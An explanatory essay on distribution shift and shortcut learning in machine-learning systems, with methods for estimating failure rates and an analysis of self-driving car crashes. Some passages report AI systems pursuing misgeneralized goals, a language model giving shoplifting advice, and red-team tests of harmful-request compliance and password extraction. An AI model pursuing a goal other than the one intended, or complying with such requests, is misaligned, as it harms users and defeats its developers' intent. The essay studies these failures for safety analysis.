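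Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, including those it couldn't use. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. Its training hadn't determined whether color or shape mattered, so this would have been a success if the designers had wanted anything yellow.

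*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects further cases. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and trained beside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included the reward it was receiving. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working, and a test of competence alone will not show that the goal is wrong.

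In a game with apples, monsters and shields, an agent trained for 25 steps at a time learned to collect shields, because monsters were almost always nearby during those steps. Over 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, now useless, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained for 100 steps did not have this problem. Another agent, which was rewarded for chopping down trees, became so good at it that it usually cleared the forest. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing. In both cases, the agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation. A developer could look for this kind of shift by letting the system run longer than it did in training.

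Language models can behave similarly without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples, each of which required asking for the values of two unknowns. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but it responded "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

InstructGPT is a less certain case. OpenAI tuned the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have contained so few harmful questions that an informative answer was nearly always right. Alternatively, the people rating its answers may have rewarded such advice, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. This second explanation points to a decision by the developer rather than an accident of generalization. An investigator would need the rating instructions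 and the ratings to choose between the two.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not how often. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, and they say their account cannot predict which goal an agent will learn. Small changes to training removed the problem in several of the games, and the paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the right goal after it continued learning in that game's new levels without any reward information. The games are also much simpler than the systems companies now sell, but the wider problem persists in newer models. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), notes that large language models still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift despite substantial work to prevent it.

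### Identical training, different failures

The two hypothetical pedestrian detectors differed only in their random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in full-sized models. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data.

They trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same photographs and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so one model might get 17 percent right and another 22. A model's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

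On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, all fifty models had nearly the same accuracy, about 25.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But any two of them gave different answers on about half the images, compared with a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. (Some of these disagreements were between two wrong answers.) Someone who had tested one of the models could therefore have predicted the next one's error rate on ObjectNet very accurately, but not its answer to a particular image. On the pixelated images, they could not have predicted even the error rate with confidence.

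D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in medical models. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. For two of the models, predicted risk related to actual risk in almost the same way on each familiar camera, but in markedly different ways on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get different results depending on which of the two it installed, though no ordinary test would have told them apart.

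The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then compared how similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between the difference in ratings and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Every version could use the stereotype as a shortcut, but some relied on it far more than others.

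It is fair to conclude from this that nobody could have known before training which shortcut a model would learn. But the developer sells the model after training, when its weights are fixed and anyone with access can test them. The developer can also train several versions and compare them under stress tests, which use deliberately unusual inputs. If the results differ widely, that suggests ordinary test scores don't capture something important about how the models behave. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, so a developer who relies on ordinary test scores alone has little reason to be surprised that the model learned some shortcut.

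### Which shortcuts a developer could have listed

Some shortcuts are visible from how the data were assembled. The teams that took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another could have recognized the danger before training, as could the designers of a game in which the coin never moves. Finding other shortcuts requires measurement, and simple tools can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one specific cue. It reports that image sharpness and contrast could distinguish COVID-19 patients from others in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking data before developing a model, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily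 help.

Researchers have discovered other shortcuts only afterward. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 percent accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned why only when they looked through the images by hand and found that the emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners and that its files were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent), so the scanner could help predict the disease. The hospital's records named the department for nearly all the portable scans, so the researchers could have compared pneumonia rates by department from the start. The difference would have given them a reason to check whether the images differed too.

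Choosing training data carefully can also fail to prevent shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second training set from a single Spanish region, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts, but the model trained on it still did much worse on outside data. Removing an obvious cue may not be enough either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favored men. Deleting applicants' names would not have fixed it, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. They add that some cues are image patterns that people can barely see.

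Developers cannot list every possible shortcut, because countless conditions stay constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that keeps booking restaurants for someone who now wants video calls. After a failure, the relevant condition is easy to pick out, which can make the shortcut look more obvious than it was. It is therefore fairer to ask whether an ordinary check of the data or a reasonable stress test would have exposed the shortcut than to ask whether the developer should have thought of that exact cue.

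### Checking a suspected shortcut

An investigator can confirm a suspected shortcut by changing only the feature involved and checking whether the model's output changes. DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for left and right, printed arrows and the edges of the image. A highlighted marker suggests a shortcut but does not confirm it, because the map does not show how the model would respond to a different marker.

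They therefore swapped the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with the disease and rose by a factor of about a million for the patient without it. Swapping the markers had a much larger effect than almost all of 1,000 control swaps, which used randomly chosen patches of the same size. The same method showed that moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the predicted odds, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

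The researchers also tested other explanations for the poor results in new hospitals. Simpler models did no better, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The drop in performance also remained when they counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease. They checked this because the two datasets may have defined "COVID-19" differently, since one relied on laboratory tests and the other on images selected for publication.

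Two explanations can predict the same behavior until someone builds a situation where their predictions differ. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the first explanation. But the part of the program that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so an investigator who read only those estimates would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

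Secondhand accounts are a poor substitute for such tests. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) cites DeGrave and colleagues for the idea that a model might rely on hospital watermarks, but their experiments concerned side markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. An engineer who removed watermarks because of this account would leave both cues in place.

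Good results at a new hospital do not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside images as well as in familiar ones. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that partly detects sex will look accurate at both but may fail at a third where the proportions differ. Developers who rely on an outside test should therefore also show that the model's answers change with the disease and stay the same when only the suspected cue changes.

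## Estimating in advance how often unfamiliar inputs will cause failures

A developer can often estimate how much worse a model will do in new conditions without knowing which shortcuts it has learned. The most direct way is to leave one hospital, city or year out of the training data and then test the model on it.

### Testing on places left out of training

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten real tasks for this kind of test. Performance fell on all ten. The table gives percent accuracy for four.

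| Task | Unfamiliar condition | Familiar accuracy | Unfamiliar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | The demographic group with the worst results | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

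The researchers chose datasets with large drops, so these figures do not show how large a drop is typical. They left out other datasets with no appreciable drop, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different locations. A developer therefore cannot rely on benchmark figures to estimate how often a particular model will fail, and has to test that model.

A model may also score low in a new place because the task is harder there. One of the ten tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, which is harder where farmers plant densely. Koh and colleagues trained one model only on other regions and another partly on the new region. In the new region, the first model scored 49.6 percent and the second scored 63.3 percent, so unfamiliarity lowered the score by about 14 points. An investigator needs this comparison to explain a failure, but the relevant figure for someone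 deciding whether to release the first model is its score of 49.6 percent.

A large dataset can also give false confidence. The tumor data contain 455,954 images, but they come from only five hospitals. A developer making a forecast about a sixth hospital has closer to five observations than to half a million.

Developers with no data from the new place can use stress tests. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, examined four of the largest open models that predict the forces between atoms. Errors were two to ten times as large on structures that lay more than one standard deviation from the training average in size, force or the way their atoms connect. A developer who plots errors this way can tell customers roughly where the model stops being reliable. But artificial changes are a less certain guide to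 real ones. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on standard photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images.

### Predicting unfamiliar accuracy from familiar accuracy

Distribution shift can occur even when researchers carefully try to reproduce the original conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from the same photo-sharing site, using images from a similar period and the original labeling instructions. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and chance could explain only about one point of that drop. Accuracy nearly returned to its original level when the researchers used only the easiest new images, so a slight difference in how people selected the images seems to have caused the drop.

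The drop was very regular, though. The models kept almost the same ranking, and a straight line described their scores:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3 percent on the original test. The line predicts 66.7 percent on the new test, and the model scored 67.0 percent.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and artificially fogged pictures. The lines fit best after a conversion called the probit, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give this line for the fogged pictures:

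$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in fog}) = 0.834 \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) - 0.228$$

An accuracy of 95 percent on familiar inputs has a probit of 1.645. The right-hand side is then 1.144, which converts back to an accuracy of 87 percent. Someone who had tested other models in fog could therefore predict a new model's accuracy in fog from its ordinary test score.

The relation breaks down for the tumor images. Models that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so underspecification explains only part of it. The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with better test scores do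 worse on unfamiliar data. A developer cannot tell from the ordinary test score alone which of these situations applies.

### Estimating accuracy without the correct answers

Fitting such a line requires correct answers from the new place, which may be expensive to obtain. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without those answers. Two models agree on an image when they give the same answer, so a developer can measure agreement without knowing which answer is right. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks followed one with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore measure agreement on familiar and unfamiliar images, fit the line, and apply it to a model's known accuracy on familiar images to estimate its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

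The average error of the researchers' better method ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight datasets where the lines held. It was about five points on the tumor and wildlife images, where the lines did not hold. The developer can check whether the agreement figures form a line before relying on the estimate. The method also does not require a large collection of separate models, since saved copies from different stages of one training run gave average errors of about two to four points.

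*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's confidence to estimate its error rate on unfamiliar inputs. If a detector is wrong on 8 percent of familiar images, the developer finds the confidence level below which 8 percent of those images fall. If 20 percent of the images from a new city fall below that level, the estimated error rate there is 20 percent. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, but in Baek and colleagues' comparison they were off by about 12 percentage points on the tumor and wildlife images.

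Both methods can fail when the models share a shortcut. If every detector in the comparison relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, they may all report with high confidence that a road without a crosswalk is empty, even when someone is on it. Both methods also require images from the new place. A company can collect these before entering a new city, but it won't have images of snow to test if it hasn't thought about snow.

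### Limiting the rate of a failure that has not happened

Testing often ends without a single serious failure. That does not prove that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each trial independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

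If a model completes $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. For example, a pedestrian detector that finds all 300 pedestrians in a night-time test probably misses fewer than 1 percent of such pedestrians.

For rare harms, the number of trials becomes enormous. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether test-driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet must drive

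$$\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a major software update would make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.

More common failures require far less testing. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show a lower rate. The hypothetical detector that misses 30 percent of pedestrians at night would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten pedestrians in a staged night test. Its developer could not cite the 275 million miles to excuse overlooking the problem.

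Large fleets eventually drive enough miles for their crash rates to be compared with human drivers'. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 35 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 38. But this evidence came only after the cars were in service, and it covers only the cities where Waymo operates, so it would not by itself support a forecast for a city with very different weather.

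### Estimating how often something new will happen

The rule of three applies to a failure that somebody has specified. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) discusses an extension to multiple events, which still requires somebody to list them. If none of the $k$ events on the list has occurred in $n$ trials, the limit on the rate of each is $\ln(k/0.05)/n$. With 100 events and 3,000 trials, that limit is about 0.25 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a single event.

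Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that needs no list while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Suppose test cars record 3,000 unusual events in 10 million kilometers, and engineers sort them by kind: a mattress on the road, a horse in a tunnel and so on. If 300 of the events are the only one of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is

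$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of events}} = \frac{300}{3{,}000} = 10\%$$

The cars encounter about 300 unusual events per million kilometers, so in the next million kilometers, about 30 events should be of kinds that are not in the log.

This works because an event picked at random from the log has no match among the other 2,999 if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 300 events in 3,000. The next event on the road is compared with all 3,000 instead of 2,999, so its chance of having no match is nearly the same.

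The estimate is fairly precise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error is at most about 0.62 divided by the number of events, however common or rare each kind of event is. For 3,000 events, that means a typical error of no more than 1.4 percentage points. Allowing for twice that error gives a range of roughly 21 to 39 new events per million kilometers, not counting the ordinary variation from one million kilometers to the next.

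A new event need not cause a failure, but the developer can use the same log to estimate how often new events will, even though nobody can yet describe those failures. If the cars mishandled 60 of the 300 one-off events, the reasoning above implies that about 60 in 3,000, or 2 percent, of future unusual events will be both new and mishandled. That is about six in the next million kilometers.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort the log. If they give each event its own category, all 3,000 are one-offs and the estimate is 100 percent. If they use a dozen broad categories, the estimate may be zero. They should therefore fix the categories before counting. They should also count twenty strange encounters at one afternoon's carnival as fewer than twenty events, because the encounters aren't independent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to deployed models by also counting situations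 that appear in the data but have too few examples for reliable performance.

The estimate also assumes that the next events come from the same source as the logged ones. *NOVA* (2026) applies the estimate to AI systems that search for new discoveries, and likewise defines it as the chance that another sample from the current system will contain something new. If the cars move to another country, the log from the first country no longer gives the rate of new events.

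### Forecasting a language model's rarest failures

A language model may receive billions of queries, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still happen often after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that will probably comply with a dangerous request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, which allows as many as 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

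Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close a query comes to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers estimate this probability, $p$, for each test query and convert it into a score:

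$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. On this scale, the highest score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so they can extend the line to far more queries than they tested.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.06 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.7 percent chance. Their scores are about −2.0 and −1.6. If every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds another 0.4, the worst query in 100,000 will score −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent.

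Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests, the figure was 72 percent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. These forecasts are crude, but they could still show a developer that a model with no failures in testing will probably fail in use. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the researchers did not study cases where this assumption is false. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method, which steers a model toward harmful answers so that they appear more often, then corrects the estimated rate for the steering.

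Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on eleven models, using real prompts marked as toxic and counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. This can happen when the test set happens to lack some rare, especially dangerous kind of prompt, because a line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about that kind.

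One solution is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small part that represents testing and a large part that represents use, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. However, a model can also become easier to forecast because it fails more. Without a rule to stop the training from raising risk scores, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

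The paper also tested a shift in which the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the other families. This raised the untrained model's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training reduced the error by a factor of about 59, almost as much as without the shift, but it used samples from the harsher families, so the experiment covers a shift that the developer has anticipated. For other shifts, the paper proves that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures, yet their worst cases can differ by any amount if the model receives enough prompts.

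### What no method can estimate

Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating a model's accuracy works for every kind of shift. They build on earlier results, which they credit to Ben-David and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues, that no method of finding the best model for a new setting works for every kind of shift. Estimating accuracy is, in general, just as hard as finding the best model. It is possible only if the assumptions about the shift determine how inputs relate to correct answers in the new setting.

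A small example shows the difficulty. A model diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a certain shadow. At the old hospital, 260 of 1,000 patients have the shadow, and 180 of them are ill. Of the 740 without it, 20 are ill. The model therefore wrongly diagnoses 80 healthy patients and misses 20 ill ones, for a total of 100 errors. At a new hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients have the shadow, but nobody yet knows who is ill.

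If the shadow is as good a sign of illness as before (covariate shift), the expected number of errors is

$$500 \times \frac{80}{260} + 500 \times \frac{20}{740} \approx 167$$

But the illness may instead be more common at the new hospital, while the shadow still appears in 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones (label shift). Then 500 patients must be ill, and the model misses 50 of them and gives 50 false alarms, or 100 errors in total. The scans are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the scans alone which number is right. If the relation between shadow and illness can change in any way, the number of errors could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

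Following up 100 patients with the shadow would distinguish the first two cases, since about 69 would be ill in one and 90 in the other. So the theorem is a poor excuse for a developer who could have obtained some correct answers. The theorem matters more when the new conditions do not exist yet, as before a pandemic, or when nobody has thought of them.

A developer can know that some unfamiliar inputs will cause errors without knowing how often. The developer can also estimate the rate after sampling the new conditions, or with good reason to think that they resemble earlier ones. Otherwise, a precise figure depends on an assumption that the developer cannot confirm from the data.

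These methods estimate how often a model will fail, but they cannot predict individual failures, because before release nobody has the exact inputs that will cause them. A developer who argues that the failure rate was unknowable should therefore be able to say which condition it had not sampled and why it could not have sampled it.

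## Searching for earlier failures of the same kind in driving investigations

Developers can also learn what to expect from past accidents. A precursor is an earlier event of the same kind as the one under investigation. A developer who knew of a precursor, or would have found one by looking, cannot easily argue that the failure was unforeseeable, even if nobody had measured how often such failures occur.

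Driving has some of the best public records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, reconstructs selected crashes second by second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, collects crash reports and recall notices. Developers keep logs of collisions and near misses but seldom publish them. Lawyers can use NTSB reports as a guide, but federal law bars the reports from evidence in suits for damages, so lawyers must prove the same facts another way.

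Similar-looking accidents can have different causes, so it helps to locate the fault in each one. In an automated car, perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software decides what the car should do. A driver or remote operator provides supervision and is supposed to step in when needed.

### Two Teslas under crossing trailers

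On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S traveling at 74 miles per hour. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 miles per hour, with the same result. Both drivers had switched on Autopilot, which controls speed and steering but relies on the driver to watch the road.

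The Williston car's data contained no sign that the car had detected the truck, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla told investigators for NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* that the camera system at Delray Beach did not track the truck consistently and that its detections never matched the radar's. Emergency braking required matching detections from both sensors.

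Perception therefore failed in both crashes, but Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. Supervision failed too. On the Williston trip, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The NTSB calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react.

It is unclear whether crossing trailers were missing from the training data, because NTSB's findings concern what Tesla designed the system to do and what the cars recorded. The side of a trailer is a common sight on American roads, but the software may still have had too few examples to learn from, or it may have detected something and discarded it.

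Even the first crash, at Williston, was of a known kind. NHTSA began research on automatic braking in 2007, and the project's eight types of collision between vehicles included crossing paths and left turns across traffic, but the researchers could not validate tests for those two. After Williston, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said it had designed its braking systems through the 2016 model year to handle crossing vehicles. This suggests that the problem was hard to solve, but also that manufacturers knew about it. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and reserved the right to act later.

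Tesla had much more warning before the second crash. In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers monitor drivers' attention better and restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla was the only one that did not officially respond. It had changed when it alerted drivers who took their hands off the wheel, but at 69 miles per hour the first alert still came after about 25 seconds. The Delray Beach driver hit the trailer 9.9 seconds after turning on automatic steering.

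### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 meters) away. The car was traveling at 44 miles per hour, or 19.7 meters per second, and Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared. At that limit, the distance it needed to stop was

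$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ meters}$$

plus some distance while the brakes took hold, so there was ample room.

NTSB traced how the software lost that time. The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later classified her mostly as a bicycle. At each change it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking or steering than Uber allowed. The software then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. Uber had also not designed it to brake hard when that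 would only make an impact less severe. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

Perception, prediction, planning and supervision all failed, but a person crossing mid-block is not an unusual input. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report qualifies this. The software could predict that someone would cross mid-block, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

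Uber later ran a newer version of the software on the recorded sensor data. The newer version recognized her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The sensors had therefore recorded enough information to recognize her that early. The test does not show whether the original training data lacked people pushing bicycles, because Uber had changed several things in the newer version.

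### Cruise's misread collision

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from investigations that Cruise commissioned, including an engineering report by the consulting firm Exponent.

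About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise taxi hit the pedestrian, its software predicted paths for her and the other car that could have led to a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before impact. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would still have avoided her, but the command to brake came about half a second later. The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after side collisions. The taxi began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before the remote staff had connected to it.

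Errors in prediction and perception contributed to the impact. The car then dragged the pedestrian because it misread the collision and followed a plan that left no time for supervision. It is not clear that distribution shift had much to do with the dragging. The software that predicted the pedestrian's path used machine learning, but the car misread the collision partly because its bodywork blocked the laser sensors' view of the area close to it.

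Short accounts can make the crash look less foreseeable than it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. But Exponent also listed as a contributing factor the taxi's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane.

Earlier complaints may have made the outcome worse. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the public and local officials had criticized its cars for blocking traffic. Uber's one-second delay was also a fix for an earlier problem. A developer who fixes a known failure therefore needs to check what the fix will do when the software misreads the situation.

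### Waymo's towed pickup, gates and chains

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backward and at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software mispredicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Waymo called the situation rare, so the training data may have contained no such vehicles, or a few that the model mishandled. The second collision shows that the first was not a fluke, but Waymo had only minutes to learn from the first before the second happened. It began updating its cars nine days after the collisions.

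Waymo had much longer to learn from its collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Carrier Management (2025) reports 16 between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* quotes Waymo's explanation that the cause was either the way the software detected the object or the way it responded. The fault could therefore lie in perception or planning, and the explanation does not show what the training data contained. But gates are common, and Waymo's records would have shown well before the sixteenth collision that its cars sometimes hit them.

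### When an earlier event counts as the same kind

Whether an accident "had happened before" depends on how one describes it. NTSB's reports on Tempe support very different answers.

| Description of the Tempe crash | Earlier cases |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian injured on that stretch of road | None in ten years |
| An Uber test car in autonomous mode striking a pedestrian | None in 37 recorded crashes and incidents |
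| A person crossing a road away from a crosswalk | A regular occurrence |

Uber could cite the first two rows, and the victim's family could cite the third. Another clue was at the site, where four signs against crossing stood beside a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway.

One way to choose between descriptions is to ask whether the same precaution would have addressed both events. Williston and Delray Beach pass this test because braking for crossing traffic, or keeping Autopilot off roads that have it, could have prevented either crash. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla using partial automation hit a crash attenuator, a cushioned roadside barrier. Braking for crossing traffic would not have helped there, but better driver monitoring might have.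 Mountain View is therefore a precursor of Delray Beach if the complaint is about supervision, but not if it is about detecting trucks.

Some apparent precursors look weak under the same test. *Software may cause improper ads response* (2022) describes Cruise's 2022 recall of software that could mispredict another vehicle's path during a left turn. Waymo's towed-pickup collisions also involved a mispredicted path, but a fix for left turns would probably not have helped with a pickup traveling backward. Waymo's later recalls concern school buses, flooded roads and, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, driving at speed through freeway construction zones. Grouping all of these as "unusual road situations" would make almost any failure count as foreseeable without helping an engineer decide what to do.

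A description of a failure can also be too narrow. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was certainly improbable, Cruise needed only to foresee that a car might hit someone and misread what had happened, and to keep the car still until a person had checked, to prevent the dragging. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating.

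### Hindsight and missing records

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event, to think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose a developer's log contains 2,000 reports that looked equally serious when engineers wrote them, and one describes a car that briefly misread a minor bump. If a car later drags someone, that report will look like a clear warning, even though the engineers had no reason to pick it out beforehand.

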